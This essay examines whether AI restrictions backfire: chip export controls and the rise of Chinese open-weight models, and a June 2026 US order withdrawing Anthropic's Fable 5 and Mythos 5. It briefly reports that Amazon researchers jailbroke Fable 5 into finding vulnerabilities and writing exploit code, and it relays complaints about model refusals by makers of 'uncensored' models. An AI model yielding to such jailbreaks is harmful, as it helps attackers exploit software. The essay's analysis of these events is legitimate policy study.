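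Meta's models also reached people whom American officials wanted to exclude. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the army, had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* argues that the case was no great threat, because the model dated from early 2023 and China by then had better ones of its own. Meta could not enforce its terms, but the researchers probably gained little by breaking them.

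### Denied access and refused requests

People who want unrestricted models may be unable to get a model at all because of an export control. They may also have full access to a model but dislike what it refuses to do under the company's content rules.

Connor Leahy and others founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as an online chat group to build an open version of GPT-3, which OpenAI was then offering only to selected users. That restriction clearly motivated the project. The group published a large collection of training text and a series of models. The largest, released in February 2022, had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. This was a substantial achievement for volunteers, but they never reached the size they had aimed for, and they relied on Google and the cloud company CoreWeave for computing power.

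The second complaint can lead to a competitor faster if open weights already exist. *AI Dungeon* was a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. In April 2021 its owner, Latitude, introduced a filter after OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual stories involving children. The filter also blocked innocent stories, and players were angry to learn that staff might read their private text. Some of them founded a rival, NovelAI, which used EleutherAI's models and opened to the public that June, about two months after the filter was introduced. This is decent evidence that the filter moved some people to a less supervised service. But the open model they moved to was weaker than GPT-3, and EleutherAI had built it for other reasons.

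Interest in open image models continued after OpenAI removed DALL-E 2's waiting list, which is rough evidence that the content policy mattered more than the wait. In December 2022, more than two months after the list was removed, a group called Unstable Diffusion raised about $56,000 on Kickstarter to develop a model for sexual images, before Kickstarter suspended the campaign. DALL-E 2's content policy still gave these donors a reason to look elsewhere, even though they could now sign up easily.

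The makers of "uncensored" language models also complained about refusals. In May 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford, who published several of these models, argued that a model on his own computer should do what he wanted. He objected that the usual models imposed American values on everyone and refused legitimate requests, such as help with violent scenes in a novel. Hartford already had the weights, because he was working with models derived from LLaMA, and easier access to a hosted model would not have satisfied him.

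These communities became much larger than the cypherpunks, whose mailing list had several hundred subscribers in its early years. The Reddit forum LocalLLaMA, which began days after the leak, has drawn hundreds of thousands of members. By July 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models, according to Özcan and colleagues. Neither figure measures resentment, because many members want privacy, lower costs or a hobby, and most of the models are variations on a few originals from well-funded companies.

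The AI communities resembled the cypherpunks most in attitude. Both groups distrusted central control and valued people who wrote software over people who complained. But most cypherpunks opposed the government, while Hartford and the *AI Dungeon* players objected mainly to the rules of private companies. More importantly, a few cypherpunks could write a complete encryption program themselves. The AI communities were very good at adapting models and running them on cheap hardware, but they depended on donated computing or a company's decision to publish for the models themselves.

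Even people provoked by a restriction may not stay opposed to it. Improve the News' *Connor Leahy* records that Leahy later founded Conjecture, a company that works to keep AI systems under human control.

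## Chip controls and the growth of Chinese open-weight models

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China (CSIS, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*). It also restricted the machines Chinese factories would need to make such chips. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. The controls grew to cover weaker chips, more countries and parts such as high-bandwidth memory, according to ITIF (2025), a think tank that opposes most of them. The Trump administration has since relaxed some of the controls. Chatham House notes that it now allows sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, with a 25 percent tariff.

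During the same years, Chinese companies became the leading publishers of open-weight models, and many critics think the controls helped cause this. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that the controls made Chinese firms self-reliant, though it concedes that the controls "undoubtedly bought time". The strongest version of the argument has four steps: the controls made chips scarce in China, the scarcity pushed Chinese laboratories to train models efficiently, it also led them to give the models away, and foreigners then adopted the free models. The evidence is good for some of these steps and poor for others.

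### Scarce chips

Chinese developers complain about access to chips. The best known of them is Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Liang apparently still thought so in May 2026, when he told investors that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) takes this from leaked minutes of the meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified the leak, but also that DeepSeek paused a funding round partly because Liang was annoyed by the coverage, which suggests that at least some of it was accurate. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the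 rival laboratory Zhipu (Z.ai), said in January 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all.

Export controls explain only part of the shortage, because Chinese companies also spend much less. Cheung and Wang put AI spending in 2025 at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology companies and less than $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed both the controls and a lack of capital, especially for start-ups. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang told the investors that the largest models now use about 800 billion parameters at a time, roughly ten times as many as China's best. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent all its new funding on computing. Free trade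 in chips would not have solved that problem, though it would have bought more computing for the same money.

In the transcript published by The Low Down, Liang says American laboratories are ahead in preparing high-quality training data because they started earlier, and that more money or chips would not help DeepSeek catch up any faster.

Some restricted chips also reach Chinese companies despite the controls. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) uses the example of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, to argue that large firms were still getting restricted chips and were training strong models on weaker chips they could legally buy. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, but Liang said it took four Huawei chips to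 match one from Nvidia.

Estimates of China's total shortage of computing power are rough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that its database covered only 10 to 20 percent of China's AI computing performance, and suggested that the controls had given Chinese owners more reason to hide their systems. But Chinese developers, American critics of China and most analysts agree that the shortage is large, and this is the best-supported step in the argument.

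### Efficient training

DeepSeek became famous for its efficiency. In May 2024 it released DeepSeek V2, which cost about one-seventieth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Two techniques made this possible. A "mixture of experts" divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, which saves computation. DeepSeek also designed a way to compress the information a model keeps in memory while processing text to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount.

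DeepSeek used both techniques in V3, released in December 2024, and in R1, released on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1's performance shocked investors and that Nvidia soon suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

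The $6 million that Fortune (2026) and many others give as DeepSeek's cost of training the model covers only the final training run of V3, on which DeepSeek built R1. It leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, so it is a poor guide to what a new company would have to spend to do the same.

There is decent evidence that scarcity encouraged this work. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models out of limited resources. In the 2026 transcript, he said that American companies do not become as good at cutting costs "because they don't have to do it". DeepSeek also trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had given slower connections to other chips to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers did a great deal of work to get around this weakness, which the unrestricted version would not have required.

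The export controls probably made Chinese laboratories more efficient than they would otherwise have been, but nobody knows by how much. Any company with less money than OpenAI has reason to economise. The French start-up Mistral faced no export controls on American chips, yet it published a well-known mixture-of-experts model before DeepSeek released V2. DeepSeek's memory-saving technique reportedly began as one young researcher's personal interest, and a team then spent months making it work.

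Efficiency gains also weaken the controls less than they first appear to. Chatham House argues that better algorithms have made chips an outdated chokepoint, which is a good argument if the aim is to keep China from reaching a fixed level of ability, because efficient methods keep lowering the number of chips needed to reach it. The argument is weaker if the aim is to keep China behind the best American models, because a laboratory with twenty times as many chips can use the same methods and still train a larger model. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and a former OpenAI employee was soon using its training setup for his own models.

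### Why Chinese companies give models away

Cheung and Wang make the best case that Chinese companies release their models openly in response to the chip shortage. They argue that China cannot match American spending on hardware, so its companies publish their models and let developers around the world improve them. Publication also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to a popular model without waiting for its developer's help.

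Publishing a model can reduce the number of chips its developer needs to serve customers, because they can run the model on their own computers or rent it from another company. It does not give the developer any more chips for training. The reduction matters most to a laboratory like DeepSeek or Zhipu, which, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, has no large cloud business of its own. The chip shortage therefore gives these companies a reason to publish, but they also have several others.

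Liang said in 2024 that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He said that it earned DeepSeek respect and helped it attract researchers, and that keeping a model secret would give only a temporary advantage. Tiezhen Wang, who used to work at Hugging Face, argues in an interview summarised by the podcast directory Brapodd that researchers like openness because the public credit helps them change jobs, and that companies like it because it is cheap marketing.

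A company can give away a model's weights and still earn money from the model. Liang told investors that DeepSeek earned most of its money from businesses. These businesses could download the model for free, so they were presumably paying DeepSeek to run it for them. ChinaTalk reports that he expected hundreds of millions of dollars from these customers in 2026.

Zhipu's case fits the chip explanation less well. The company still kept its main model closed in 2024, two years after the first controls. Li Zixuan, one of its directors, said that it changed its mind after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek. He also said that Zhipu had to publish its models to enter the American market, because customers there would not trust a service run by a Chinese company. Political mistrust of China can therefore encourage open release independently of chip controls.

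Companies under the same controls have also made different choices about publishing their models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Baidu's chief executive defended closed models until the company reversed course in June 2025. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but held back Qwen 3 Max, and Chinese media reported that its engineers wanted to publish everything while its managers wanted more revenue from hosted models. ByteDance may have less need to publish because it is rich enough to serve its own customers. That reasoning doesn't fit Alibaba, which is China's leading cloud provider and has published more popular models than anyone else. A better explanation for Alibaba is that free models bring customers to its cloud.

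Latecomers outside China have also released open models. Mistral and Meta used them to compete with OpenAI in 2023, and neither had trouble buying American chips. Meta's models also gave a head start to Chinese companies, many of which first built on Llama or copied its design.

The dates don't fit the chip explanation very well either. The Chinese government endorsed open-source AI in its 2017 national plan, and researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu released GLM-130B, a large open model, in August 2022, two months before the first controls. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, and DeepSeek its first models that November. The controls were in force by then, but Chinese companies still had chips they had bought earlier, including DeepSeek's 10,000 Nvidia A100s, and could buy the H800 until October 2023. Open release in China therefore began before the shortage could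 have become severe. The shortage may help explain why companies continued to release open models, particularly after 2024, when others had seen R1 succeed.

State policy is the hardest explanation to separate from the controls. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek had received little or no direct government support before it became famous, and that Beijing has mostly helped by funding education, research and computing infrastructure. But officials have their own reasons to like open weights, since a ministry or bank can use a downloaded model with secret data and without worrying about losing access to it. Farrell and Newman describe this kind of hedging, and every American restriction strengthens the case for it. The policy may not last, since officials have begun discussing limits on publishing the most advanced models.

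### Counting downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the best data on how many people use these models. It tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and the gap then grew quickly.

| Developer's home | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
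| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Lambert and Brand checked this against two other measures. One is the number of derivatives, or new models that people make by adapting an existing one. Chinese models were the basis for 10 percent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 percent in February 2026. The other is traffic on OpenRouter, where Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models rose from 2.8 percent to more than 70 percent in 14 months. All three measures have flaws, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by so much.

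The download totals are still easy to misread. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, so a program that fetches the same model for each test it runs can add thousands, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the later data, so some of the growth since China took the lead may come from automated traffic that they would previously have filtered out.

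Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads, partly because they are cheap to run and convenient for automated tests. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral.

Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about four-fifths of the Chinese total. Other Chinese models had roughly 210 million combined, less than a third of the American figure. China's lead in downloads therefore comes mostly from one company with a large cloud business. It also comes mostly from models small enough to train without huge numbers of advanced chips, which are not the models Washington was most worried about when it imposed the controls.

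DeepSeek looks more important on other measures. It had 47 percent of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, and V3 and R1 handled up to three-quarters of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter in June 2025. But by January 2026 DeepSeek's share of that traffic had fallen to 31 percent, and Xiaomi, a phone maker that had released its model the month before, had 27 percent. Users who switch this easily are probably choosing whichever model is cheap and good at the time.

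None of these figures measures how many people stopped using closed American models. The OpenRouter shares compare open models only with one another, and Lambert and Brand classify downloads by where the model's developer is based, not where the user lives. Other evidence of foreign adoption includes Singapore's decision to build its national language model on Qwen. Meinhardt and colleagues report that many American companies use Chinese models because the models are free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough.

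American companies also left much of the open-model market to competitors. Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37 percent in January 2025 to zero that August, after the disappointing release of Llama 4, and Meta released few models afterwards. The best Chinese open model had already passed the best American one on a popular leaderboard in December 2024. The open models OpenAI published in 2025 did very well. Six months after release, the larger one had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age. If more American companies had published strong open models, Chinese models would probably have a smaller lead, with or without chip controls.

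### Studies of companies under export controls

Economists have studied earlier, narrower export controls, where they can compare affected companies with similar unaffected ones. The most relevant study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), supports part of the backfire argument. It examined the 2007 rule that Stout cites, which restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The US government first proposed to control 77 types of product, then dropped 18 of them. The study compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

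The companies that lost access spent 49 percent more on research and applied for 41 percent more patents. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the controlled products. This is good evidence that a restriction can make people work harder on substitutes. But the affected companies' imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by 55 percent, so they had not simply replaced the American products with other foreign ones. More patent applications also don't necessarily mean more finished products. Officials dropped the 18 products partly because they mattered less to the military or were easier to buy elsewhere, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways.

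Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found the opposite effect for companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. They matched 182 listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced the number and quality of their patents. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. This fits the idea that a restriction cuts companies off from foreign help as well as giving them a motive to innovate. Companies in fields that supplied the listed companies' technologies, however, produced slightly more patents.

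These results conflict less than they seem to, because losing a product is different from losing a research partner. But *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reviews several other studies of the Entity List that found listing increased research spending or patents, so the effect on innovation remains uncertain. Most listed companies shrank but survived. In the paper's own analysis, listing reduced companies' revenue by 58 percent and their employment by 33 percent, but did not significantly weaken the measures that predict bankruptcy.

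In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) compared American suppliers that had a Chinese customer added to the US export control list with American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to other Chinese customers. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected within 20 days, a total loss of $130 billion. Over the next three years, their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers who were not on the list, probably because they feared these customers would resell the goods, and did not find enough new customers to replace them.

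The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers at home, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers in other countries also sold them more. For example, the companies bought more chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands restricted those sales too. This is clear evidence that controls move business to a country's rivals, but weaker evidence that the Chinese companies got equally good products, because a count of suppliers, like the 1990s counts of encryption programs, doesn't measure quality.

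These comparisons are hard to repeat for the 2022 chip controls, which apply to all of China and leave no unaffected Chinese laboratory to compare with DeepSeek. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) instead measures how often programmers copied AI projects on GitHub before and after four American policy changes. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after those of December 2024. Either launch would have increased interest in AI projects even without a change in export policy.

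### Weaker models, openly released

The controls could therefore have both slowed Chinese AI and made it more open, and evidence for one effect is not evidence against the other. Developers' complaints and the spending figures suggest that Chinese laboratories would have trained stronger models with more chips. The evidence that the controls led them to publish more models is weaker, but the controls plausibly added to the commercial and political reasons these companies already had for doing so. As Commey observes, chip controls may slow the training of future models, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

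If chip controls are a major reason Chinese companies release open models, relaxing the controls might lead companies like DeepSeek to keep more of their models closed and sell access, as ByteDance does. But if these companies release open models mainly to win customers, recruits and prestige, they would keep doing so after the controls ended, and having more chips would make those models better.

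## The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a test

The US government introduced the chip controls in stages over several years, so their effects are hard to separate from other developments in Chinese AI. The order against Anthropic began on a single evening and ended 18 days later, and several companies publish figures on which models their customers use. This allows an event study, which compares what happened around a dated event with what earlier trends would have predicted. Such a study should detect customers who changed models within days, but is much less likely to detect a government's decision to build its own model.

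### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg (2026) quotes its main demand, that Anthropic get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models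 stayed on sale, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day.

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed restricted (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

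Fable 5 came back with a new filter trained to block the technique that had worried officials. Anthropic says the filter blocks it more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

### Why the department acted

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the broad reason that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials separately told Anthropic they knew of a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found it. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

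Anthropic accepts that the technique worked but disputes that it mattered. It reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. If so, the Amazon report was a poor reason for the order, because foreigners could already do everything it described with other models. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. The tests also don't rule out that someone could have found a broader bypass, which would have mattered more because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model.

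How the government reached its decision is also disputed. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This history gives critics some reason to suspect a political motive, but the evidence for one is circumstantial.

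### The backfire reading

Graylin and Rosenwasser make the best-known argument that the order backfired. They call Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2, a day after the order, "the market's reply". The following day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana then advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence and that users around the world have lost trust in American suppliers.

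They are right that Chinese companies advertised their open models after the withdrawal. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai posted that "some frontier models can suddenly become unavailable" and that it believed in a different path. Z.ai also promised "no regional limits" in the description it published with GLM-5.2, as SemiAnalysis notes. MiniMax promoted its open weights after the shutdown too, according to *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, a blog post by Kilo, which resells access to such models.

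Z.ai's shares rose more than 30 percent in Hong Kong on Monday 15 June. But the order and the launch of GLM-5.2 fell on the same weekend, so the rise could reflect either. The shares had also risen more than 800 percent since January, mostly before anyone knew about the order.

### What Z.ai could change in a day

The letter arrived at 5.21 am on 13 June, Beijing time. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on the 13th and published the weights on the 16th, as Willison (2026) explains in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore date the open release three days too early. On the 13th, GLM-5.2 was still a hosted model that Z.ai could have withdrawn.

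On the day of the launch, Z.ai promised to release the weights the following week, according to Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* (2026), and it did. It may have brought the launch forward by a few days to exploit the news. But it had already trained the model, so T₁ and T₀, the release dates with and without the order, can hardly differ by more than days or weeks.

The models in the other examples would also have existed without the order, though it gave all their suppliers a sales argument. MiniMax's M3 was on sale before 4 June. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blogger's study of the 18 days, describes Rio's model as an adaptation of Qwen and Sakana's Fugu as a model with only 7 billion parameters that coordinates other models.

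An order could still speed up the next generation of models by bringing customers and investment to their developers. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, but SemiAnalysis reports that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai may have done this work faster because of the order, but we can't tell from the release date alone.

### Where the 61 percent figure comes from

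Many articles about the order cite the claim that Chinese models have 61 percent of usage on OpenRouter. Graylin and Rosenwasser use it to argue that the earlier chip controls failed, but a reader of an essay about the June withdrawal could easily mistake it for a result of the withdrawal. Ullah was already repeating the figure by April, before the withdrawal, and credited it to the commentator Rohan Paul.

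The 61% figure comes from a single week in February, nearly four months before the order. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported on 25 February that Chinese models had processed 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that went through the platform's ten most popular models. An archived copy of the ranking, from OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), has slightly different totals but gives the same percentage.

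The 61 percent figure also covers only traffic to the top ten models. The whole platform processed about 12.1 trillion tokens a week at the time, so the Chinese models in the top ten had about 44 percent of all traffic. Chinese models outside the top ten would add to that share. Graylin and Rosenwasser compare the 61 percent with a figure of under 2 percent in late 2024, but that earlier figure is a share of all traffic.

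Free offers also raised the February figure. Kilo Code, a programming tool, gave its users MiniMax M2.5 free for a week from 12 February, and its competitor Cline ran a similar promotion. M2.5's traffic nearly tripled in a week and made up almost half of the Chinese total. If its traffic had stayed at the previous week's level, the Chinese share of the top ten would have been about 52 percent.

Chinese models were nevertheless gaining share on OpenRouter before June. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese developers' share of the traffic it tracked rose from 15 percent to 52 percent in the year to April 2026, while Anthropic's fell from about 25 percent to 12 percent. American companies sent 4.5 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025 and more than 30 percent in every week from 8 February 2026, according to Quartz (2026). In the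 week before the order, the four most popular models on the platform were all Chinese. Blaming the order for Chinese models' success on OpenRouter therefore requires evidence that they did better than this trend after 12 June.

### Traffic during the shutdown

*Quantitative Analysis* has the most useful data on this. It gives weekly shares of the text that OpenRouter users sent to each developer's models. The blog concludes that GLM "ate" Anthropic's share, but the combined share of the Chinese developers in its table suggests a different conclusion.

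| Week in June | Anthropic | GLM-5.2 | Four other Chinese developers | Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 59.1% | 65.8% |

GLM-5.2 grew quickly, but DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi together lost slightly more than it gained, and the Chinese total hardly moved. On these figures, GLM-5.2's release mainly shifted traffic among Chinese developers, which one would expect from a good new open model even without an order against Anthropic.

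The size of Anthropic's loss also depends on the starting week. The blog measures it from the week of 9 June, when people were trying Fable 5 for the first time. Measured from the week before that, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points, and its traffic rose by about a fifth because the whole platform was growing.

The daily figures fit the backfire reading less well, because the surge coincided with Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 rather than with the order. If customers had switched from Fable 5 to Chinese open models, some should have gone to GLM-5.1, Z.ai's existing model, as soon as the shutdown began. Its traffic averaged about 63 billion tokens a day before the order, then fell to 42 and 36 billion over the weekend and recovered only to 50 billion on Monday 15 June. The jump to 231 billion came on Tuesday, the day Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, and GLM-5.2 replaced the older model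 within days.

February provides a rough placebo test. Washington had not withdrawn any model then, yet traffic to Z.ai's newly released GLM-5 rose by 158 percent in a week. New GLM models can evidently attract heavy use without a US withdrawal.

This study is one blogger's work, and it has errors. It lists Z.ai's share as zero in early June, although its daily figures for GLM-5.1 imply nearly 2 percent. The developers' shares in the table add up to almost 100 percent in the first two weeks but only about 95 in the last. If all the missing traffic went to other Chinese companies, the Chinese share rose by almost four points instead of falling by one. The study also covers only part of the platform. It counts 29 trillion tokens in the week of the order, whereas OpenRouter reported 47.1 trillion for the week to 15 June, according to Digital Today. These gaps could hide a moderate shift to Chinese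 models, but probably not a large one.

Chinese models did gain ground later in the summer. In July they took the top five places on OpenRouter for the first time, according to *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026). By early September they had about 79 percent of the traffic in the top ten, calculated the same way as February's 61 percent. Their share among American businesses on the platform had reached a high of 46 percent by early July, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* later put it at 60 percent.

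A delayed reaction to the order could explain part of this rise. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 over the same summer, and the September leaders included models from Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai that had not existed in June. The rise also continued a trend that was more than a year old. The order's effect should be clearest in the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable, and the Chinese share stayed roughly level in those weeks.

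### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes it easy to move between hundreds of models, so they probably switch much more readily than a bank that has spent six months fitting one model into its systems. OpenRouter's data should therefore exaggerate short-term switching, which makes the small effect in June more convincing. But the data leaves out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud company, and a large foreign business was more likely to buy in one of those ways.

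OpenRouter users care a great deal about price. OpenRouter's analyst told Quartz that the Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the best American ones. CodeSOTA estimated from model prices that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic had 12 percent of the tokens but 46 percent of the spending, while the Chinese developers had 52 percent of the tokens and about 22 percent of the spending. A million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5 and $3.48 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Someone willing to pay Fable 5's price is not a typical OpenRouter user, and might well have gone back to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 instead of switching to a cheap open model.

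Tokens are also a poor unit for counting customers. OpenRouter warns on its rankings page that token totals do not measure users, requests or spending, and that some models use more tokens than others for the same text. Willison reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found GLM-5.2 produced about 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. A customer who upgraded and did the same work would therefore have generated about two-thirds more tokens. Free versions of models also still distort the rankings, and two were in the top ten in September.

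These problems make it hard to say even how popular Chinese models were just before the order. Digital Applied's *OpenRouter June 2026* (2026) put their share at more than 45 percent on 4 June, while the figures in *Quantitative Analysis* add up to 67 percent for the same week. Figures from the same source can be compared over time, but comparing one source's figure from before the order with another's from after it could produce almost any result.

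### What businesses paid for

Ramp, a corporate card company, publishes monthly figures on how many American businesses pay for each AI supplier. According to Willison, the figures draw on about 70,000 companies. Data on American customers is useful here because Anthropic's shutdown cut them off from Fable 5 as completely as it did foreign customers.

Anthropic gained customers during the shutdown. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4 percent, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that it rose to 43.5 percent in July and 43.8 percent in August. The share paying OpenAI, the obvious American alternative, fell by 0.1 percentage points in June.

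Ramp's best indicator of how many businesses use open and Chinese models is the share of AI customers who pay for platforms that run them. It was 4.5 percent in January, according to Fortune (2026), 5.8 percent in June and 6.1 percent in July. The share rose by about a quarter of a percentage point a month both before and after the order. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* adds that businesses buying AI for the first time "most definitely" do not choose Chinese or open models, and that the growth comes from companies that already spend heavily on AI. Interest in cheap models also began before the order. DeepSeek led Ramp's list of fast-growing software suppliers on 8 June, according to WinBuzzer's *DeepSeek Leads Ramp Trending Software List as Firms Weigh Cheaper AI* (2026).

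Data from Vercel, whose AI Gateway connects companies' software to many models, gives mixed evidence on whether the order helped Z.ai find customers. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 11 percent of the gateway's tokens in April to 29 percent in June. Daily use of GLM-5.2 grew about fiftyfold between 16 June and the end of the month, and a Vercel manager told Quartz that customers had adopted it faster than any other model the company tracked in 2026. This faster adoption is the best evidence that the order helped Z.ai. But GLM-5.2 was also the highest-ranked open model and cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, and Vercel attributes most of the growth in open models since April to DeepSeek.

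Spending shifted much less than token use did. Open models accounted for under 4 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway in June. Anthropic accounted for 61 percent, down from 65 percent in May but in line with April. Vercel's figures cover whole months, so they don't separate the eleven days before the shutdown from the rest of June.

The order hurt Anthropic for a time. The Financial Times reported in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* that the company's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's action, and has since recovered. Consistent with this, *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, by Slash, another payments company, put Anthropic's share of its customers' AI spending at 48 percent in June and 68 percent in July. Slash doesn't say how many customers it counted, and its figures swing widely from month to month, so they are weak evidence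 on their own.

The recovery may have been quick partly because few people had come to depend on Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. Its use on Vercel had already reached 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8, but customers could return to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. In their dependence on Fable 5, they were more like the Beijing students than the people whom China cut off from Instagram. An order that also removed Anthropic's older models would have been a much harder test of the backfire claim.

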